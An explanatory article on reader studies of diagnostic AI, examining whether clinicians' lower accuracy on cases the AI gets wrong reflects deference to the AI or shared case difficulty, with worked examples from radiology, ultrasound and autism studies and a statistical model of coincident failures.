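# Case Difficulty and Deference in Reader Studies of Diagnostic AI

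## Reader studies and the cases an AI gets wrong

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's scan, tissue slide or clinical record and returns a finding, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. In most clinical uses a human still makes the final decision, so the accuracy that matters is that of clinicians using the software. Researchers measure this accuracy with a reader study, in which clinicians (the "readers") interpret a fixed set of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know.

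Readers in these studies usually do poorly on the cases that the AI got wrong. They may have given up a sound judgement because the AI contradicted it, or the cases may have been so hard that readers would have failed on many of them without the AI. The difference matters because a hospital can train its staff to question a bad suggestion, but that training doesn't help with a scan that nobody can read. Published reports often give too little information to tell these explanations apart.

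### How a reader study works

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) is a typical reader study. Thirteen US physicians looked for eight abnormal findings, such as misplaced great vessels of the heart, in 750 still images. Each physician read every image twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with the output of a commercial program called Sonio Suspect. Statisticians call this a fully crossed multi-reader multi-case design.

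To mark a reading right or wrong, researchers need a reference standard, the evidence that determines the correct answer for a case. It can be a biopsy, a later examination or the verdict of an expert panel. Morisset and colleagues used panels of three experts, who decided by majority vote whether each image showed the abnormality. The experts saw single images and did not know the eventual diagnosis. Panels make mistakes, and when they do, researchers count a correct AI output as an error.

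Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a reader calls abnormal, and specificity is the share of normal cases that a reader calls normal. Working alone, the thirteen physicians averaged a sensitivity of 54.2% and a specificity of 80.7%, so they missed nearly half of the abnormalities and raised a false alarm on about a fifth of the normal images. With the program, their average sensitivity rose to 88.5% and their average specificity to 87.9%.

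Most fetal scans are normal, so a random sample of 750 images would contain too few abnormal ones to give a useful estimate of sensitivity. Researchers therefore enrich the test set with abnormal cases, which made up a third of the images here. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such programs for sale, accepts this practice in its guidance on detection software for radiology, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). It also accepts "stress tests", which researchers weight toward cases that clinicians find challenging. But it warns that readers may behave differently once they sense that abnormal cases are common, and it advises manufacturers not to choose cases for enrichment based on how the device performed on them.

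The readings without AI form the unaided arm. In a cross-over design, like that of Morisset and colleagues, readers see the same cases with and without AI in separate sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. In a sequential design, the reader records an answer without AI, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. Some studies have no unaided arm, and others publish only its overall average, which gives little information about the cases the AI got wrong.

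### Natural errors, difficulty and deference

A case is AI-wrong if the AI's output disagrees with the reference standard and AI-right if it agrees. An error is natural if the program itself produced the wrong output for that case. Experimenters can also assign an error by choosing or altering the output that readers see. All the wrong outputs in the fetal ultrasound study were natural errors.

Case difficulty is the probability that a reader without AI gets the case wrong. The lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) estimated it as one minus the unassisted accuracy of eight pathologists on each case. This estimate is coarse because, with eight readers, it can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. It also depends on who the readers are, since a case that trainees get wrong may be routine for a specialist.

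Deference occurs when a reader shifts their judgment towards the AI's output because the AI gave it. The term implies no blame, since a reader who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one has also deferred, and the patient benefits.

Automation bias is the broader term for favouring automated suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes it as a tendency to over-trust such suggestions and discount contrary evidence, and divides the resulting mistakes into two types. Clinicians make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. For example, a physician who misses a malformed heart because the program did not flag it has made an omission error.

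### From low accuracy to "misled"

The disputed inference is that wrong AI outputs mislead readers, because readers who see the AI's output score lower on AI-wrong cases than on AI-right cases. The aided gap is these readers' accuracy on AI-right cases minus their accuracy on AI-wrong cases. The inference rests on an assumption that reports seldom state, which is that the two groups of cases are equally hard to read, so the same clinicians would have scored the same on both without AI (an unaided gap of zero).

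Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable, but an AI's natural errors are not randomly distributed across cases. A faint lesion or a borderline history that caused the program to err may well make the diagnosis harder for a human too.

Clinicians can do much worse on the cases an AI gets wrong even when they don't see its predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure and asked which treatments they would order. Without AI, the clinicians chose correctly 76% of the time where the model's prediction was accurate and 62% of the time where it was not, a gap of 14 points (about one in nine predictions in the "inaccurate" group was in fact correct). When they saw the predictions, the figures were 81% and 50%, a gap of 31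 points.

Seeing the inaccurate predictions did harm in this study, lowering clinicians' accuracy on those cases by 12 points. But someone who had only the aided figures, and who assumed that the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong were equally hard, would have estimated the harm at 31 points. Of the extra 19 points, 14 were a difference that existed without AI, and 5 came from accurate predictions that helped clinicians. This help is easy to overlook. Even if the two groups of cases were equally hard, an AI that improved readers' accuracy on the cases it got right and had no effect on the cases it got wrong would still produce an aided gap.

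### An autism decision aid

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew the disputed inference from a much smaller experiment in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Their program searches a child's clinical notes for sentences that match the criteria for autism in DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, and suggests a diagnosis based on the number of matches. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two with the program and two without, for a total of 84 decisions. The researchers' eight cases included two, code-named River and Obany, on which the program's initial suggestion was wrong.

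Participants decided correctly in 20 of 32 readings (62.5%) when the AI's suggestion was right and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. Leroy and colleagues write that accuracy "dropped" to 40.0% and that the divergence "is characteristic of automation bias". "Dropped" implies a fall from an earlier, higher level, but the two percentages come from different children's cases.

The paper reports unaided accuracy for River but not for Obany. For River, 3 of 6 readings were correct without the program and 2 of 6 with it. The overall unaided accuracy of 66.67% is an average over all eight cases, so it doesn't show how participants did on Obany alone.

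The group sizes imply that five participants read Obany unaided. Unaided accuracy on the two cases the AI got wrong was therefore between 3 of 11 (27%), if all five were wrong, and 8 of 11 (73%), if all five were right. Aided accuracy was 40%, so without the missing figure, the published results fit anything from a 33-point loss on these cases to a 13-point gain.

River is also a poor case to draw conclusions from. The researchers mistakenly left a sentence in the notes stating that River had autism, which was the correct answer, and half of the unaided readers still got it wrong. The two AI-wrong cases may not have been typical either. The researchers had sorted cases by how many relevant behaviours the notes mentioned, and River and Obany both fell in the middle band, whereas four of the six AI-right cases had either many such behaviours or few. The middle band probably holds more of the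 close calls, both for a program that counts behaviours and for a clinician.

The better evidence for deference in this study is the split by training. Participants who had not completed medical training were right in none of 4 readings when the program was wrong and in 11 of 16 when it was right. Those who had completed it were right in 4 of 6 and 9 of 16, respectively. The interaction between training and the program's correctness was statistically significant (p = .031), but the main effect of correctness was not. Leroy and colleagues take the interaction as a sign that trainees accept the output uncritically, and they may be right, since trainees scored 3 of 4 on River alone and 0 of 2 with the program. But trainees would also fail more often on cases that take experience to judge, even without the program, and those reading River alone may have relied on the leaked sentence. Trainees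 made only four readings when the program was wrong, which is too few to settle the question.

The same phrasing appears in reviews. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) lists as evidence of harm that reader accuracy "fell sharply when AI suggestions were incorrect". Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as open to confounding and treats their results as hypotheses. But someone who reads only the quoted sentence cannot tell whether accuracy fell on the same cases or differed between two sets of cases.

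### Agreement with a wrong output

The inference in the fetal ultrasound study depends on the verb "followed". Morisset and colleagues report that readers followed the program in 70% of its false negatives, the abnormal images it failed to flag.

Several neighbouring percentages in the paper are unusable. False negatives and false positives make up 26% and 64% of the program's disagreements with the reference standard. The remaining 10% is unexplained, though it might be findings for which the program returned "can't be analyzed". The paper reports that readers followed 76% of the false positives and did not follow 30%, which adds up to 106%. Elsewhere it gives the share not followed as 23% or 24%. Only the 70/30 split for false negatives is the same throughout.

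In this tally, a physician "follows" a false negative when she reports no abnormality on an image where the program reported none. This includes physicians who saw the defect but dismissed it because the program hadn't flagged it, as well as those who never saw it and would have missed it without the program too.

Research on human reliance on AI measures agreement and switching separately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer. The 70% is an agreement fraction restricted to the program's misses. A switch fraction would come closer to measuring deference, but it requires each reader to give an answer before seeing the output.

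Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found them divided on how to judge it. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which judges only the final answer. Another ten used an "appropriateness" view, which also considers the person's initial answer.

| Reader's own answer | Final answer after a wrong AI output | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
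|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |

In the top row, the traditional view counts a reader who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong as over-reliant, although the AI changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis cite Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 and object that the traditional measures cannot separate a real judgement about the advice from a simple overlap between the human's decisions and the AI's.

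In the ultrasound study, the size of the overlap depends on how hard the program's missed images were. Without the program, physicians missed 45.8% of all abnormalities. If the images that the program missed were of average difficulty, physicians would have appeared to follow it on about 46% of them without seeing its output, leaving about 24 percentage points for deference to explain. If those images were hard enough that physicians alone missed 70% of them, there would be nothing left for deference to explain.

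The results for individual findings suggest that difficulty played some part. Readers overrode the program's misses mainly for two findings, an abnormal or missing stomach bubble and unequal or missing heart ventricles. FDA's (2025) clearance summary for the same program reports unaided performance on each finding as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those two findings have the highest unaided scores of the eight, 0.84 and 0.74. Shared difficulty would explain why readers overrode the program mostly where they read well alone, though confident readers may also defer less.

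Neither Morisset and colleagues nor the FDA reports the physicians' unaided accuracy on the images that the program missed. Subtracting the physicians' aided accuracy on those images from their unaided accuracy would give the same-case loss. A mammography experiment made a comparison of this kind as early as 2004. Calculating the loss here would not take a new experiment, because all thirteen physicians read all 750 images without the program.

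## Why AI errors and reader errors often fall on the same cases

The readers in a study look at the same images as the program. If a fracture lies outside the frame of an X-ray, both will miss it, even if neither influenced the other. Other images are hard for the program but easy for people, or the reverse, so how often their errors coincide depends on what makes the cases hard.

### Sources of difficulty

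Some cases are hard because the image lacks the information needed for the diagnosis. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese study of mammography software, classified 10 of 127 cancers as non-visible. Excluding those ten raised the program's area under the ROC curve from 0.897 to 0.930. Radiologists who had only the mammograms would have lacked the same information.

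Researchers can also withhold available information from both the readers and the AI. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, had seven radiologists look for fractures in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones break easily. The two consultants who set the reference standard knew why each X-ray was taken and could look at any earlier ones. The seven readers and the program had only the images.

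Poor image quality also makes cases harder for both AI and readers. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested a program that looks for neck fractures on CT scans. It missed 15, and in three of those cases severe streaks and motion blur lay over the fracture. The researchers excluded another scan because motion had badly degraded it.

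Faint or hidden signs are usually hard for both AI and readers to detect, though not always equally. All 15 fractures that the neck program missed were at most 10 mm long, with the bone shifted by no more than 3 mm. In breast imaging, one of the subtlest signs is architectural distortion, a slight pulling of the tissue with no visible lump. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, it accounts for roughly 12–45% of the cancers that radiologists miss. Architectural distortion and dense breast tissue were also among the features of cancers that AI tended to miss in a Korean study of 1,097 invasive cancers, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*

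But some faint signs are much harder for people than for software. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, radiologists missed 15 of 197 hip fractures in which the broken ends had not moved apart, and the program missed 2. People also work under conditions that don't affect software. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* lists time pressure and uneven expertise among the reasons emergency departments overlook fractures.

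An atypical presentation is hard for a program if it differs from the images used in training, and hard for a person who has seen few cases like it. The fracture program that Pauling and colleagues tested had a specificity of 84.6% in an earlier study of children in general. In children with osteogenesis imperfecta, whose bones look unusual after repeated breaks and repairs, its specificity fell to 57.1% per examination. The seven radiologists, all with a special interest in children's imaging, averaged 76.5% on the same examinations without AI. Their experience helped them raise fewer false alarms than the program, though they still raised many.

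Normal anatomy can also cause errors by both AI and human readers. The program in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* mistook children's open growth plates for fractures, with confidence scores above 0.73. A junior radiologist and an emergency physician, both working without AI, also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures.

Finally, a finding may be clearly visible but fit two diagnoses. Specks of calcium in the breast, for example, can be harmless or a sign of cancer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had two radiologists examine 304 places that a mammography program had wrongly marked as suspicious. The radiologists found small calcifications at 105, areas of increased density at 99, and nothing abnormal at 23 (8%). Most of the false alarms were therefore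 on features that a human reader would also have to assess, although many readers would have judged them correctly.

A weak program makes errors that have little to do with how hard a case is for people. In *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, a general-purpose AI model reported no significant fracture in 568 cases, but specialists diagnosed a fracture in 184 of them. A program that misses so many fractures will miss some that are easy for people to see, and a reader who agrees with it on those cases does not have the excuse that they were difficult.

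### Measuring difficulty

The unaided error rate is the most direct measure of case difficulty, but it depends on the readers' habits as well as on the image. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 skin lesions, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Unaided accuracy on one harmless mole was 6%. But participants called 59% of the lesions cancer, although the researchers had told them that only about a fifth of such lesions were. A group less afraid of missing a cancer would probably have found that mole easier to judge and the real cancers harder.

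Reader disagreement is easier to collect, since it needs only two or three readers and no known answer. In the neck CT study, two radiologists independently read all 328 scans and disagreed on 25. The AI was wrong on 10 of those 25 (40%) and on 19 of the other 303 (6%), so the radiologists' disagreement helped identify scans that were hard for the AI.

The comparison is partly circular, because these two radiologists also helped set the reference standard. When they agreed on a scan, their answer became the correct one, so the study could not record an error they shared. Sung and colleagues also excluded eight scans on which the experts reached no majority or could not decide, which removed some of the hardest cases. Readers can also agree on a wrong answer. The mole that 94% of lay participants misjudged produced more agreement than any of the other 14 lesions, so a researcher who measured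 difficulty by disagreement would have rated it the easiest.

Expert ratings, which the 2004 mammography experiment used, have a different weakness. The experts often know, or can guess, that there is something to find. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), at least three radiologists reviewed mammograms of women who developed cancer within a year of a negative reading and sorted the cases by how much had been visible, with categories such as "missed-reading error" and "minimal signs". A lesion that looks obvious to someone searching for it may have been hard to spot among a day's worth of normal scans.

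Ratings can even suggest that cancers missed by people are easier for people to see than cancers missed by AI. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) showed 14 radiologists 15 cancers that an AI program had missed and 11 that at least one human reader had missed. The cancers missed by people were larger (a median of 21 mm, against 9 mm for those missed by the AI), and the radiologists more often rated them very visible (26% of ratings, against 17%).

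The radiologists also hardly agreed with each other on visibility. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.12 for the cancers the AI missed and 0.15 for those people missed. Ten of the 11 cancers people missed came from one hospital, so the difference in size may not hold elsewhere.

Model confidence is available without extra work, and it gives some information about how hard a case is for human readers. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, ran a program on mammograms that radiologists had already read without it. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. Its median score was 80.9 for cancers the radiologists had also found and 33.4 for those they had missed.

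In the skin lesion experiment, however, the AI's confidence was a misleading guide to human difficulty for both easy and hard cases. The AI was 94% confident that a melanoma was benign, although 86% of participants had correctly judged it to be cancer. It was also fully confident, and right, about the mole that almost everyone got wrong. Confidence reflects how hard a case is for the model, so a researcher who uses it as a stand-in for human difficulty assumes the overlap that the study should test.

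### When the recorded answer is doubtful

All of these measures except disagreement and model confidence usually require someone to know the right answer. If the reference standard is wrong about a case, an AI and a reader who both diagnose it correctly will be marked wrong, and the case will look like one on which the AI misled the reader.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without, four weeks apart. A public repository supplied the images and a grade for each knee, from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe). The researchers chose the images so that the classifier disagreed with the repository on 15 of the 50, and students would see both good and bad advice.

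The researchers then had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images again, without seeing the repository's grades or the AI's output. This panel gave 23 of the 50 knees grade 1, meaning doubtful arthritis, and judged five knees to be arthritic that the repository had recorded as healthy. In all, the panel put 28 images in a different category than the repository had, and 11 of the AI's 15 recorded errors were on those images. The AI's recorded error rate was 39% on the disputed images and 18% on the rest.

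The five knees whose label changed from healthy to arthritic under the panel's grades illustrate the mechanism. The AI had reported arthritis on three of them, and students had agreed with it in 101 of 153 readings. Those 101 readings counted as over-reliance on a wrong AI under the repository's grades but as correct answers under the panel's. The AI had called the other two knees healthy, so 51 readings that had counted as sensible agreement became over-reliance.

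Changing the reference standard also changed the apparent benefit of the AI. When answers were scored against the repository's grades, the AI raised students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. Against the panel's grades, on the 27 knees not in grade 1, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant effect. Most of the original gain came from the 23 doubtful knees, where the classifier, which was trained on the repository's grades, moved students towards the repository's answer.

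Baltay and colleagues showed that the same student answers support different conclusions about reliance, depending on which experts decide what is correct. They don't claim that the panel was right and the repository wrong. The panel members agreed poorly among themselves (a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades) and gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may simply have applied a stricter standard. The researchers also looked for signs that the classifier had learned the repository's mistakes and found none in this set of images.

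### How much the errors overlap

To measure overlap, a researcher needs unaided readers' error rates on the cases the AI got wrong and on the cases it got right. If the first rate is higher, the AI and the readers tend to err on the same cases. Few papers report both rates, but they can be calculated for four studies.

Two of these compared software with radiologists' routine reports. Jung and colleagues studied 454 women who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) covers 621 fractures that radiologists at a Hungarian hospital had reported on before they had access to AI. The other two are the osteogenesis imperfecta study and the skin lesion experiment.

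| Study | Cases compared | Unaided readers wrong where the AI was wrong | Unaided readers wrong where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Breast cancers | 79% (145 of 183) | 24% (66 of 271) |
| Pauling and colleagues | Fractures in fragile bones | 24–44% | 5–17% |
| Gurabi and colleagues | Fractures in emergency patients | 7% (5 of 76) | 12% (63 of 545) |
| Cao and colleagues | Skin lesions, lay readers | 43% | 48% |

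The radiologists and the program both missed 145 of the breast cancers, compared with about 85 expected if their misses had been unrelated. Much of this overlap must be due to images that lacked the information needed to find the cancer. Doctors found 211 of the 454 cancers by means other than the standard mammogram, such as ultrasound or MRI. When a cancer was not visible on a mammogram, the researchers gave the program the most recent mammogram from the preceding year.

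The program's errors and the radiologists' errors barely overlapped on the emergency fractures, and the radiologists did slightly better on the fractures that the program missed. The reference standard may explain some of the difference from the breast cancers. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that nobody saw on the mammogram. But in the fracture study, a specialist decided from the same X-rays whether a bone was broken, and an expert then reviewed the cases on which the program and the radiologists had disagreed. If a fracture was too faint for the specialist to see as well, the study would have counted the bone as healthy and would not have recorded the shared miss.

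Gurabi and colleagues describe one case that both the AI and the readers missed but the expert caught, a small chip off a wrist bone that was reliably visible only in the side view. The expert panels in the fetal ultrasound study also worked from the images alone and had the same limitation.

In the osteogenesis imperfecta study, the program missed 80 fractures. Five or more of the seven radiologists, reading without AI, found 52 of these, and at least three missed each of the other 28. Overall, five or more radiologists contradicted the program 86 times and were right 76 times. This is weaker evidence against overlap than it appears, because a count of disagreements leaves out the cases that the program and the radiologists both got wrong.

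The published counts set limits on the overlap. The program missed 80 of the 206 fractures. Most radiologists found 52 of those 80, but individual radiologists missed them 52 times in total. The other 28 account for at least 84 misses (three radiologists each) and at most 196 (all seven). The radiologists therefore had 136 to 248 misses in 560 readings of the fractures that the program missed, or 24% to 44%. They each missed 41.4 of the 206 fractures on average, or about 290 in total. That leaves 42 to 154 misses in the 882 readings of fractures that the program found, or 5% to 17%. The radiologists were much better than the program on this unfamiliar disease, but they still failed more often on the fractures that it missed.

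In the skin lesion experiment, participants' unaided accuracy varied widely across the three lesions that the AI got wrong. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, 86% were right about the first, a melanoma, 74% about the second, a harmless mole, and 12% about the third, another harmless mole. Average unaided accuracy was slightly higher on these three lesions (57%) than on the twelve that the AI got right (52%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

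After participants saw the AI's suggestions, the averages were 27% and 77%, an aided gap of about 49 points. None of that gap arose because the AI-wrong cases were harder. But there were only three AI-wrong lesions, and one more like the third would have reversed the unaided gap.

Other comparisons give only half of the information. In the Korean study, radiologists also missed about a third of the invasive cancers that the AI missed, but RSNA's article doesn't report how many AI-detected cancers they missed. In a separate RSNA report (2025), a program caught about a third of the cancers that were discovered after a negative mammogram. It therefore missed most of them, but the set included only cancers that radiologists had missed. Van Winkel and colleagues introduced the opposite bias by choosing 26 cancers on which the program and at least one reader had disagreed.

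Researchers therefore have to measure overlap for each program and each set of cases, and it can differ between misses and false alarms. The program that Jung and colleagues tested also raised false alarms for 28 of 454 women without a new cancer. Radiologists working without AI had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative, so they were wrong on only 11% of the program's false alarms, compared with 79% of the cancers it missed. If radiologists using this program did badly on its misses, difficulty could account for most of the failures, whereas deference would be the more likely cause if they did badly on its false alarms.

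## How shared difficulty lowers accuracy without any deference

When an AI and its readers tend to fail on the same cases, the readers will score lower on the cases the AI gets wrong even if they ignore the AI. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe a model that can be used to calculate how much lower. They were studying software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, but took the model from research on why separately written programs fail together.

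### Programs that fail together

Engineers build some aircraft and railway signalling systems to run two or more versions of the same program, written by separate teams, hoping that when one version fails another will not. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand and their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only one input in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why engineers can't count on this. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

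Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even without any contact between the teams, because some inputs are harder for everyone. They illustrate the point with two coins that are both tossed under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under the first condition and a 60% chance under the second. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of tosses, the average of 16% and 36%, compared with 25% if the two results were independent.

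Neither coin affects the other, but seeing one land tails is some reason to think that the second condition applies, and therefore that the other coin is tails too. The other coin lands tails 52% of the time when the first does and 48% of the time when it doesn't. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

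Their model uses a single measure of difficulty for all the programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs written by different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. Strigini and colleagues applied the same idea to a machine and a human reader.

### The size of the gap

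For each case x, let m(x) be the probability that the AI gets it wrong, and let the case difficulty, h(x), be the probability that a reader without AI gets it wrong. The AI's error rate, q, is the average of m(x) over the test set, and the readers' error rate without AI, r, is the average of h(x). The covariance of m(x) and h(x), C, is the average of m(x) × h(x) minus q × r. It is positive if the cases that are harder for the AI also tend to be harder for readers.

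The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

P(both wrong) = qr + C

The accuracy gap follows in a few steps. Dividing by q gives the readers' error rate on AI-wrong cases:

P(reader wrong, given AI wrong) = r + C/q

Readers are wrong on a share r of all cases, so they are wrong while the AI is right on a share r − qr − C. Dividing that by 1 − q gives their error rate on AI-right cases:

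P(reader wrong, given AI right) = r − C/(1 − q)

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the gap:

Gap = C/q + C/(1 − q) = C / (q(1 − q))

This is the unaided gap. It is also the aided gap for readers who see the AI's output and pay no attention to it.

The derivation assumes that the AI and the reader fail independently on any given case, so that an AI error on that case doesn't change the reader's chance of getting it wrong. This is reasonable for readers who never see the AI's output. Deference violates the assumption, because a reader who defers is more likely to get a given case wrong if the AI did. Strigini and colleagues used the joint-failure equation only for the step of noticing a suspicious area, and they doubted that the assumption would hold even there once readers could see the software's marks.

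A stronger assumption, easily confused with this one, is that the AI and the reader fail independently once the true diagnosis is fixed. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) adopt it in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* as a baseline for studying when a clinician and an AI together outperform either alone. They describe it as an idealised setting in which neither has access to the other's output, and they accept that it may fail in practice. Keeping the two apart is not enough to make their failures independent, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. If their failures were independent, radiologists working alone would miss the same share of the cancers an AI missed as of the cancers it found. In the study of breast cancer survivors described earlier, they missed 79% of the cancers the AI missed and 24% of those it found.

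Statisticians who combine laboratory tests have the same problem. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can be assumed independent given the diagnosis only if they are based on different biology, as when one looks for visible tissue damage and the other is a DNA test. Otherwise, the probability that both tests detect the disease is the product of their sensitivities plus a covariance term. A radiologist and a program that examine the same image are much closer to two tests based on the same biology.

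### A worked example

Strigini and colleagues illustrate their model with a set of cancers, 80% of them easy and 20% difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. They chose these numbers to be realistic in size, but did not measure them on a real product. Suppose readers who ignore the software miss 14% of the easy cancers and 60% of the difficult ones. These two rates are invented here, but they are close to the overall rates in the original illustration (14.3% and 60.5%), where readers do respond to the software.

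In a set of 1,000 cancers, the expected numbers are:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 56 | 744 |
| Difficult cases | 82 | 118 |
| All cases | 138 | 862 |
| Reader errors on easy cases | 7.8 | 104.2 |
| Reader errors on difficult cases | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Reader accuracy | 58.7% | 79.7% |

Readers are right on about 59% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 80% of the cases it gets right, even though the AI has not influenced their answers. This 21-point gap arises because difficult cases make up 59% of the AI's errors but only 14% of its correct outputs.

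The formula gives the same answer. The AI's error rate q is 0.138 and the readers' error rate r is 0.232, so if their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 3.2% of cases, but they are both wrong on 5.7%. The difference, 0.025, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.138 × 0.862 gives 0.21.

The gap also depends on the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues compare the 80/20 mix, which represents a trial, with a 90/10 mix, which represents ordinary practice. With the 90/10 mix, the same readers and the same AI would produce a gap of 15 points. Adding difficult cases to a test set can therefore widen the gap even if readers use the AI in the same way.

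In real data, people's accuracy can drop by more than this on the questions an AI gets wrong, even when they cannot see the AI's answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human answers to 3,957 questions that arise in checking AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. For each question, they used the most common answer among three people. Without AI assistance, these answers were correct on 62.5% of all the questions but on only 36.7% of those that the AI model Sonnet got wrong.

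The published shares imply that the committees were right on about 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, which makes the gap about 40 points. The committees and the model were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been unrelated. The difference, about 0.09, is the covariance, which Shi and colleagues call "excess joint error". Part of it may come from pooling eight datasets, some harder than others for both people and the model, just as the example pools easy and difficult cancers.

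### When the covariance is zero or negative

Strigini and colleagues also consider two ways to improve their imaginary software, by cutting its error rate tenfold on easy cases or tenfold on difficult ones. The table below shows the effect of each improvement when readers ignore the software, so their own error rates stay at 14% on easy cases and 60% on difficult ones. It also includes a program that misses 7% of the easy cases and 7% of the difficult ones.

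| Program | AI error, easy | AI error, difficult | Covariance | Reader accuracy, AI wrong | Reader accuracy, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7% | 41% | 0.025 | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Improved on easy cases | 0.7% | 41% | 0.030 | 42.9% | 80.1% |
| Equal on both | 7% | 7% | 0 | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Improved on difficult cases | 7% | 4.1% | −0.002 | 80.1% | 76.6% |

Improving the software on easy cases widens the gap from 21 to 37 points, because nearly all its remaining errors are on difficult cases, where readers do badly anyway. The better software has no effect on readers, but someone who compared the two versions and took the gap as a measure of deference would conclude that it misleads them more.

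If the covariance is zero, readers who ignore the AI are equally accurate on AI-wrong and AI-right cases. This happens if the AI is as likely to fail on easy cases as on hard ones, or if all cases are equally hard for readers. Any difference in aided readers' accuracy between these two groups must then come from chance or from the AI's influence, whether helpful or harmful.

Researchers sometimes multiply error rates, which assumes that the errors have zero covariance. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) has a table in which a person who is 80% accurate and an AI that is 60% accurate both fail on 8% of hazards, which is 20% times 40%. The text limits the argument to weakly correlated errors. But those two accuracies are compatible with any joint failure rate from 0%, if the person catches everything the AI misses, to 20%, if the AI misses everything the person misses.

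When the covariance is negative, readers who ignore the AI are more accurate on the cases it gets wrong than on the cases it gets right. In the last row of the table, the difference is about 3.5 points. The emergency fractures described earlier showed a similar pattern.

A negative covariance can hide deference. Suppose readers began to defer to the program in the last row, losing 3.5 points of accuracy on its errors and gaining nothing on the other cases. The aided gap would be about zero, so a researcher who looked only at the gap would report no harm.

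Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could justify assuming negative covariance for real programs and concluded that the dependence between failures has to be measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about people who check software written by AI.

### The index t(x) and hidden mixtures

Most readers in a study do see the AI's output and may respond to it. Strigini and colleagues therefore built a second model, which drops the assumption of independence. They sort cases into classes and define an index for each class x:

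t(x) = P(reader wrong, given AI wrong) − P(reader wrong, given AI right)

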